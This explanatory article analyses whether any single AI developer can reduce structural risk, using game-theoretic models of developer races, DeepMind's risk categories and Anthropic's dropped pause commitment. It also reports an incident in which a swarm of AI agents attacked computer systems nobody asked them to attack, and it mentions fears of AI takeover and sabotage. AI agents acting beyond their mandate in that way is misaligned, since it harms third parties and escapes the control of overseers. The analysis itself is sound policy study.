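# The argument that no single AI developer can fix structural risk

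## Structural risk and collective action problems

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing only one of them. The standard examples are races between developers, the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state, and the decay of institutions such as courts and newspapers. Some researchers, and some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also argue that no single developer can remove these harms by making its own products safer, because the harms come from the interactions as a whole. This argument relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

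Overfishing works in much the same way. Suppose a hundred boats fish one bay, each lands ten tonnes a season, and the stock can replace six hundred tonnes. The fleet takes a thousand tonnes and the stock shrinks. If one captain cuts back to six tonnes, the fleet still takes 996, the stock shrinks almost as fast, and the captain loses the income from four tonnes of fish. If all hundred captains cut back to six, the fishery lasts. Otherwise the stock keeps shrinking, even though nobody is trying to destroy it and no equipment has failed.

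### Accidents, misuse and structure

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), brought the idea into AI policy with a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system for a harmful purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, taken by a malicious user or a careless engineer. On either view, changing that one agent's behaviour would reduce the danger considerably. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same if one agent behaved differently. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

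Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but any part they played would not fit the category of "accident" or "misuse", since the trains ran as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a similar possibility in nuclear deterrence. AI that could find hidden missile submarines would make a state fear for its ability to strike back. That fear would give even a defensively minded government a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed might not involve AI.

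They also looked at the reverse effect, of competition on the technology. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

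The Uber case is a good argument for looking at incentives, but it does not meet this section's definition. Uber alone could have left the emergency braking on, and the pedestrian would probably have lived. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a way of looking at risks that can be useful even when a single firm could have fixed the problem.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later made the perspective into a category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out the laboratory's plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most mental tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks. Structural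 risks are harms that arise from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would have happened despite a change in "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". No human or AI intends these harms, according to the paper, and their causes work slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The paper excludes the whole category from its technical plan, largely because the remedies often require new norms or institutions.

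Under DeepMind's test, a harm is structural if changing one person or one system would not have prevented it. The test does not mention companies. A large developer employs thousands of people, runs many systems, and can change its policy for all of them at once, so a harm could pass the test even if a single company could have prevented it. The claim that no developer can fix structural risk needs a stricter test, under which changing a whole organisation would not have prevented the harm either. DeepMind's test also covers only prevention, and a developer that cannot prevent a harm may still be able to reduce it, delay it or make it less likely.

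Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as cases where no single agent is at fault, but fault is a separate question from whether one agent could have prevented the harm. In the overfished bay, one could reasonably hold every captain partly at fault for taking more than a sustainable share, even though no captain could have saved the fish alone.

### Three harms that people call structural

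In a race, each developer reasons that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies this reasoning as an obstacle to slowing AI development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this can become a "race to the bottom" on safety. When one company cuts back on safety work to gain speed, its rivals' prospects worsen, which gives them a reason to cut back on theirs.

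Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation, and that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, if organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not.

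Institutional erosion is the weakening of courts, the press, universities and similar bodies through the widespread use of AI. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems cause this through their ordinary functioning. They say these systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from each other, and that civic institutions cannot keep their purpose under those conditions.

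Much of this is prediction. The structural risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were still mostly theoretical in March 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents. Competitive pressure on safety has a longer record, as the Uber crash shows.

### What makes something a collective action problem

"Collective action problem" is a narrower term than "structural risk", though people often treat the two as synonyms. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one in which all agents would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that it is in its own interest not to. Pollution by companies is an example. A price war is another, but it benefits customers, so the public should not want every collective action problem solved.

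Some structural risks are not obviously collective action problems. DeepMind's list includes the risk that AI companions may distract people from more genuine relationships. That could happen to someone whose neighbours had all given up their companions, so the harm need not depend on what other people choose. To show that a harm is a collective action problem, one has to identify the players, their options and what each of them gets.

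In this example, two AI developers, A and B, each choose to be *careful*, which means testing a new system thoroughly and delaying it if necessary, or *fast*, which means skipping most of that. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a firm, including revenue, reputation and its own share of any disaster. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

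A firm's *best response is* the choice that serves it best, given what the other firm does. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so none would gain by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. So a game can have several equilibria, and the players may not much like the one they are in.

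### The prisoner's dilemma

In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A's payoff is 3 for being careful too and 4 for being fast, since it then reaches the market first. If A expects B to be fast, A's payoff is 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. Being fast is A's best response either way, so game theorists call it a *dominant* strategy.

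A does better by going fast, however much it trusts B to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful is worth 3*p* to A on average, while going fast is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is one point more for any *p*. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

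According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story behind its name, about prison sentences, to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists.

### The stag hunt

The payoffs are different if both firms fear a disaster enough, or value a trustworthy industry enough, that each would rather both be careful than race ahead of a careful rival.

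| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are fast. The game is named after a story of Rousseau's, which Skyrms (2001) made the starting point of *The Stag Hunt*, an address on the social contract. In the story, a party of hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but when a hare runs past, a hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves to chase it.

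In this game, A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from going fast, so being careful is better when *p* is greater than two thirds. At a probability of 60 per cent, A expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from going fast, so it goes fast. At 70 per cent, the figures are 2.8 and 2.7, so it is careful. Two firms that both want the careful outcome and know it is the best one available can therefore still end up racing if each gives the other only a 60 per cent chance of holding back.

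Whether this counts as a collective action problem depends on the definition. An older one, which Jon Elster drew from the economist Thomas Schelling, required that each player gain by not cooperating whatever the others do. It covers the prisoner's dilemma but not the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues deliberately loosened it, so that each player need only gain by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. Under their definition, two firms in a stag hunt have a collective action problem if they distrust each other, but not once they trust each other.

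### Changing incentives and changing expectations

An observer who sees two developers racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are in, but the remedy depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because a firm that fully believes its rival's promise to be careful still gets 4 by going fast and 3 by keeping its own promise. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for going fast would be enough, since going fast would then bring less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 0 against a fast one.

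In the stag hunt, each firm will be careful if it is more than two thirds confident that the other will be too, so the payoffs don't have to change. A record of kept promises or a look at the rival's safety tests might give it that confidence. Better payoffs still help by lowering the confidence a firm needs. If a firm that was careful alone received 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half.

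With the numbers used here, a penalty of just over one point solves the prisoner's dilemma but not the stag hunt. In the stag hunt it only lowers the threshold to about one third, so two firms that deeply distrust each other would still race. Removing the bad equilibrium altogether takes a penalty of more than two points. Askell and colleagues are therefore not quite right that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt. Their broader point still holds that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because trust is a remedy there but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

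Real developers also interact more than once. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each responds to a rival going fast by going fast from then on. A firm that goes fast first gains one point that year and loses two in every later year. As Askell and colleagues note, this kind of repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma payoffs similar to those of a stag hunt, at least for firms that care about later years and can see what their rivals are doing.

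Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development, and the answer may depend on the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues, writing about states, distinguish a "Trust" world, where coordination is the barrier, from a "Preemption" world, where a race is the only stable outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the level of disaster risk helps determine whether only racing, only restraint or either one can be an equilibrium.

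Small changes in the assumed payoffs can change whether racing is the better choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the case for racing, which they reject, with the prisoner's dilemma above, except that two racers get 2 each. They then argue that racing is more dangerous and winning less valuable than advocates of racing suppose, so they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the revised table, a racer does as well as a restrained player if the other side holds back and better if the other side races, so any doubt that the other side will hold back still favours racing. If racing alone were worth 2, the table would be a stag hunt, and restraint would be the better choice for anyone who thought the other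 side more likely than not to hold back.

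## The argument and its published versions

Companies, journalists and researchers usually put forward only part of the argument that one developer cannot fix structural risk. In full, it has four steps:

1. The risk is an equilibrium outcome. Many firms, users and governments produce it together, and none of them would gain by changing its own choice alone.
2. If one firm does change its choice, the others carry on as before.
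3. One firm's technical choices, such as how it trains, tests and releases its models, therefore have a negligible effect on the risk.
4. The risk therefore lies outside that firm's safety work, and governments or other institutions have to deal with it.

Suppose a developer worries that businesses are handing decisions to AI agents because companies that keep people in charge are slower. It could build its agents to ask for a person's approval before making any important decision. On this argument, customers annoyed by these requests would switch to a rival's agents and businesses would hand over about as many decisions as before, so the developer should leave the problem to legislators.

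### Four claims about acting alone

Someone who says that one firm "can't fix" a risk may mean that its action would be insufficient, negligible, fully offset or harmful. The fishing bay shows how these differ. In this version, four boats catch 250 tonnes each, 1,000 in total, while the stock can still replace only 600. One captain then cuts her catch by 100 tonnes.

| Claim about the cut | The fleet's catch afterwards | What would make the claim true |
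|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 900 tonnes, still above 600 | The other three boats land 750 tonnes between them |
| Negligible | Barely below 1,000 tonnes | The cut is tiny beside the fleet's catch, as it was with a hundred boats |
| Fully offset | 1,000 tonnes | The other boats catch the 100 tonnes she left |
| Harmful | More than 1,000 tonnes | Her old customers turn to a newcomer, who lands more than she gave up |

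Whether a cut is negligible depends on its size relative to the problem, so a cut can be insufficient without being negligible. The fleet has to cut 400 tonnes, and this captain cuts a quarter of that. When a hundred boats shared the bay, a captain who gave up four tonnes contributed one per cent of the cut needed.

A negligible cut is not necessarily offset either, because even four tonnes of fish stay in the sea unless the other captains respond by catching them. If they catch exactly what she left, the stock is no worse off than before, so the claim that her cut does harm needs a further premise. The newcomer in the table provides one. Another would be that she was the only captain who counted the fish, and that she stopped counting when she fished less.

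What the captain should do also depends on which of the four claims is true. If her cut is merely insufficient, she can make it and press for a quota as well. If it is negligible, her effort would probably do more good elsewhere. If the others will offset it, she should first find a way to prevent that. She should keep fishing as before only if the cut is harmful.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers claim

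Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of Google DeepMind's technical safety plan partly because these risks need new norms or institutions, which makes them harder for a developer to address. They also argued that structural risks are a much bigger category than the others, and that each one often needs its own approach. A single technical solution for all or most of them is unlikely, and people may need a broad political discussion even to agree on what would count as a solution.

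These reasons show at most that a developer's own action is not enough. A particular structural risk could still have a partial technical remedy, just as many diseases have a drug that helps even though no single drug treats most diseases. Shah and colleagues never say that a developer's effect is negligible.

They expect much of their technical work to be relevant. Better alignment techniques, which are ways of getting a model to behave as its designers intend, would let developers train models towards targets that nobody can specify precisely. A legislature could then require, for instance, that AI companions not encourage people to withdraw from their friends, and developers would know how to comply. This legal remedy would depend on technical work that a single laboratory could have done.

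DeepMind's researchers therefore arrive at something like step 4 without going through steps 2 and 3. They limited their paper to technical methods against misuse and misalignment, and left structural risks for future work. That is reasonable for a long paper, but it gives developers no reason to disregard structural risks when designing a product.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

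Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a collective action problem to justify a change in its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a published safety framework that ties the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

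Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic said it did so because the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research or work for the public's benefit. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

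This claim that acting alone can be harmful applies only to a pause. In the same document, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. A pause would make the world less safe only if the harm from Anthropic falling behind outweighed the danger that its own next models would have added, and Anthropic estimates neither.

The company had other reasons for the change too. Anthropic (2026) reported in its announcement that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, but that stricter safeguards might prove impossible without collective action. One example was a security standard for keeping the most capable state-level hackers from stealing a model. RAND, the research institute that defined the standard, considers it currently unachievable and expects that meeting it would take help from national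 security agencies. Anthropic's claim is about what one company can do, and a safeguard beyond a company's means can still be very effective if somebody pays for it.

Williams and Freund describe another reason, which does not depend on what rivals do. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced very costly measures or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, so it had an incentive not to do so.

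The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. So the promise to pause already depended on rivals' behaviour before 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, does not see the race as a coordination problem.

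Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, repeats the argument almost word for word. But since April Anthropic has said that it may pause in cases that its formal commitments about competitors do not cover, so it evidently doesn't believe that a unilateral pause would always do harm.

Anthropic makes this argument about catastrophic risk in general, and most of the dangers in its policy are not structural in DeepMind's sense. DeepMind's researchers would class a terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon as misuse, and sabotage by an AI system as misalignment. Such dangers still involve a collective action problem, because each developer's safeguards apply only to its own models. Even if a filter always stops Claude from helping to make a weapon, an attacker can try another company's model. Gradual disempowerment is different because people could lose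 influence even if every developer's models behaved as intended. An argument that one company cannot keep weapons expertise away from terrorists therefore does not automatically apply to the loss of human influence.

### Claims about incentives and authority

Many public versions of the argument are about firms' incentives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". This pressure may explain why no company slows down alone, but it doesn't show how much would change if one did. John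 Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented when signing that he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Anthropic has described its own incentives in similar terms. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Rivals can learn from this how Anthropic would respond to them, but again not what a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve.

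Some versions claim that slowing down alone would be harmful, at least to American interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. The claim depends on how quickly Chinese developers would catch up and what they would do with the lead, neither of which can be inferred from a prisoner's dilemma.

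Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* takes a bleak view of incentives but assumes the opposite of step 3. It argues that companies have every incentive to release ever more powerful models with few guardrails. The "tragedy" it describes is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. Their lack of interest would hardly matter if the companies had no effect on the outcome.

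OpenAI's position concerns who should have authority. In a June 2026 report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, and that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. One can agree with this and still believe that a single lab could change the pace a great deal. The worry about leaving the decision to one lab makes most sense if that lab's decision would affect the pace.

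Step 3 also conflicts with the views of Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He writes that Anthropic's founders expected a careful company to reduce the overall risk from AI, partly because others would copy its practices. This is consistent with the company's policy, since a pause could do harm even if better safeguards did good. Both beliefs favour the conclusion that Anthropic should keep building advanced AI, which suits it commercially, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence of each.

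### Having no incentive and having no effect

The first gap in the argument is between step 1, that the risk is an equilibrium outcome, and step 3, that one firm's choices have a negligible effect. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 1, because equilibrium means only that no firm would gain by changing course alone. Such a change could still affect everyone else.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, two firms that both go fast get 1 each, and a firm that is careful alone gets 0. Suppose the chance of disaster, again with invented numbers, is 20 per cent if both firms go fast, 12 per cent if only one does and 4 per cent if neither does. If both are going fast and firm A switches to being careful, A loses a point and the chance of disaster falls by two fifths, from 20 to 12 per cent. A still has no incentive to switch, because its payoff includes only its own share of the damage,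 and most of the damage would fall on the public.

If the middle figure were 19.9 per cent instead of 12, A's switch would do almost nothing, and the firms could still face the same payoffs and end up in the same equilibrium. The payoffs determine whether a firm will want to switch, but the effect of switching depends on how the harm comes about, including how much of it comes from that firm's products.

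Step 2, that the others carry on as before, does not follow from step 1 either. Checking whether a set of choices is an equilibrium means changing one player's choice while holding the rest fixed. Real rivals may see the change and respond. In the stag hunt from the previous section, both firms going fast is an equilibrium worth 2 to each. But if A can show B, before B chooses, that it has irrevocably decided to be careful, B gets 4 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so A's change moves both firms to the better equilibrium. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, B would still go fast, because that would bring it 4 instead of 3.

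So step 2 needs evidence about the game and about what rivals can observe. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause could have credibly signalled that the company took the risks seriously and galvanised action on the problem. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If Anthropic is right, at least one unilateral step influenced its rivals, although a company gives up much less by adopting a framework than by pausing.

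### What is true by definition

Defining a structural risk as one that no single organisation could have prevented by changing its behaviour can also make the argument look stronger than it is. Under that definition, no AI company can prevent a structural risk alone, but this would be true even if there were no such risks. Anyone making the argument still has to show that actual risks meet the definition.

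Weighing the boxes for AI means asking whether one developer could have prevented each risk. DeepMind's definition does not answer this question, because it covers changes to one person or one system, and a developer runs many systems. A developer also chooses default settings that most users never change, and may set technical standards that other companies build on.

A single developer might be able to reduce some of the structural risks on DeepMind's own list. One is that AI could lock in people's values if everyone relied on the same assistant for morally important decisions. The company that made the assistant could have it set out several moral views instead of recommending one, and the change would reach every user. People would still depend on one supplier, but there would be much less pressure towards uniform values. Since the change would affect only one system's behaviour, it is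 doubtful whether the example meets even DeepMind's definition of structural risk.

Another risk on the list is the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI systems. This looks like a better example of a risk that no single developer can fix, because thousands of employers and public agencies decide separately what to hand over, and most of them could change suppliers. Calling it structural still doesn't prove this, because if most of those organisations bought their agents from one company and switching was expensive, that company's defaults could have a large effect.

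A separate problem with step 4 is that a firm's safety work could include more than technical choices, even if those choices had a negligible effect on some risk. Anthropic declined to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but pledged to promote them by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and advocating policies. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The more that reducing a risk depends on collective action, the more of a firm's safety effort should arguably go into bringing that action about.

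Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorts measures, rather than risks, by how many parties they need. A company can give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, sometimes with government support because of legal obstacles. Other measures require agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei proposes all three kinds partly to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems, so a developer that called this risk "structural" and left it to governments would neglect a step it could take alone.

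## Whether the race between AI developers is a collective action problem

The argument's first step is that the risk is an equilibrium outcome. This is easiest to test on races, because economists and philosophers have modelled them mathematically for more than a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later work still draws on.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

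Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

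A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the skill gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

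Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team chooses total safety.

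With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5, each team's safety level is 0.75, the risk of disaster is 25 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.375. If both chose total safety, each could expect 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.90 against a totally safe rival wins 56 per cent of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.508. The rival's best reply is to cut its own safety to 0.84, and the two continue in ever smaller steps towards 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. It is a collective action problem because both teams would be better off at total safety, but each has a reason to leave it.

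The result depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. This table gives the risk of disaster when µ = 1.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Three teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

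Adding a third team doubles the risk in the first column, because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by gambling. Halving the enmity reduces the risk in that column to zero.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Its safety level is the gap between it and the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. Extra teams always add risk when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. They reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough,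 because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

### What one careful team achieves in the model

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a team that is more careful than the equilibrium requires, but their assumptions are enough to work out what would happen. The two teams who know nothing about capabilities are each at a safety level of 0.75. If team A switches to total safety and team B doesn't react, the risk of disaster falls from 25 to 16 per cent. A's payoff also falls, from 0.375 to 0.347, so A has no incentive to switch.

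If B sees A make an irrevocable switch before choosing its own safety level, B's best reply is 0.90. B is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster it causes. The risk drops to about 5 per cent and A's payoff rises to 0.437, so A is better off for having been cautious.

The opposite can happen when developers know each other's capabilities. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.2, a follower has 0.7 and enmity is 1. In equilibrium the leader's safety level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader raises its safety level to 0.75, its score falls to 0.45, and the follower can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.25. The risk then rises to more than 75 per cent. Anthropic's worry that a pause could make the world less safe fits this case, in which the rival is close behind, knows it, and considers losing as bad as a disaster.

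### Five conditions for cooperation

The race in the 2013 model has a finish line, but Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of each other. They think such a race can still reduce safety if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they treat as an assumption because latecomers do better in many markets. They argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

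A company in this position does better by cooperating, which here means developing responsibly, when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. The other letters are its payoffs: *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it races against a cooperating rival, and *d* if both race. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this, one for each letter. The last column is a judgement on how each stood in late 2026.

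| Factor | What favours cooperation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A high *p* | Weak |
| Shared upside | A high *a* | Stronger than in 2019 |
| Low exposure | A *b* that is not too bad | Weak |
| Low advantage | A low *c* | Weak, perhaps worsening |
| Shared downside | A low *d* | Stronger than in 2019 |

The shared upside looks stronger because Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Amodei called in September for slowing frontier AI development, as Fudenberg and Koh report. The shared downside has also become easier to see. Amodei was partly reacting to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei feared that such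 a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The other reason he gave for slowing down makes cooperation harder. AI now speeds up the development of new AI, so a few months' head start may be worth more than it used to be. That increases how much a developer gains by racing past a careful rival, and how much the rival loses. Trust between companies is weak because they can keep their best models to themselves for a time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside audits but doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

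### Deadlock

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down at all, so he doesn't see them as racing reluctantly just to keep up. He explained why in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In his view, some don't believe in the risks, and some may accept a chance of destroying the world in exchange for a chance at the most successful business in history. If Anthropic slowed down, he said, these developers would be glad, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to recruit.

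Game theorists call a game with such preferences *deadlock*. These payoffs, again invented, describe two developers that both have them.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Going fast is the dominant choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both firms also do better when both race than when both are careful, so they have no collective action problem. The public, whose payoffs aren't in the table, may still be much worse off. The firms have no reason to negotiate a slowdown, and reassuring them about each other's intentions would change nothing. A government could still stop them, but it would need a penalty of more than three points to make care the better choice whatever the other firm does, compared with just over one point in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section.

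One such developer is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose A has the stag hunt payoffs from the first section and B has these. B will go fast whatever A does. A knows this, so it goes fast too, because that gets it 2 and being careful gets it 0. A would gladly sign an agreement, but B would not. Karnofsky sees Anthropic's position roughly this way.

In a deadlock, rivals won't follow a developer that slows down alone, but slowing down can still be useful. A rival already going as fast as it can won't speed up merely because a competitor has stopped, although it may pick up the competitor's investors and staff. Karnofsky expected AI progress to slow somewhat if Anthropic dropped out, and to slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. He still thought leaving would be bad on balance, because a careful company can do good at the frontier, for example by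 developing cheap safety measures that others adopt. His case against stopping therefore depends on how much good Anthropic does by continuing, which can't be determined from its rivals' payoffs.

He gives little evidence about those rivals. In the passages where he makes the argument, he names no developer that wants to race. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder and its president, as 80,000 Hours disclosed. After the interview, Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support for a joint slowdown. Their statements are weak evidence against him, since a company can safely praise a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen.

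### When all the racers share the danger

Whether a developer is in a deadlock may depend on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research.

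The next table uses one set of the paper's illustrative values, in which safety research moves at half the top speed of development. The first column gives a single rate that sums up how dangerous it is to keep racing. The payoffs are for two firms that start level with each other and with safety research.

| Danger of racing | Each firm's payoff if both race | Each firm's payoff if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
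|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
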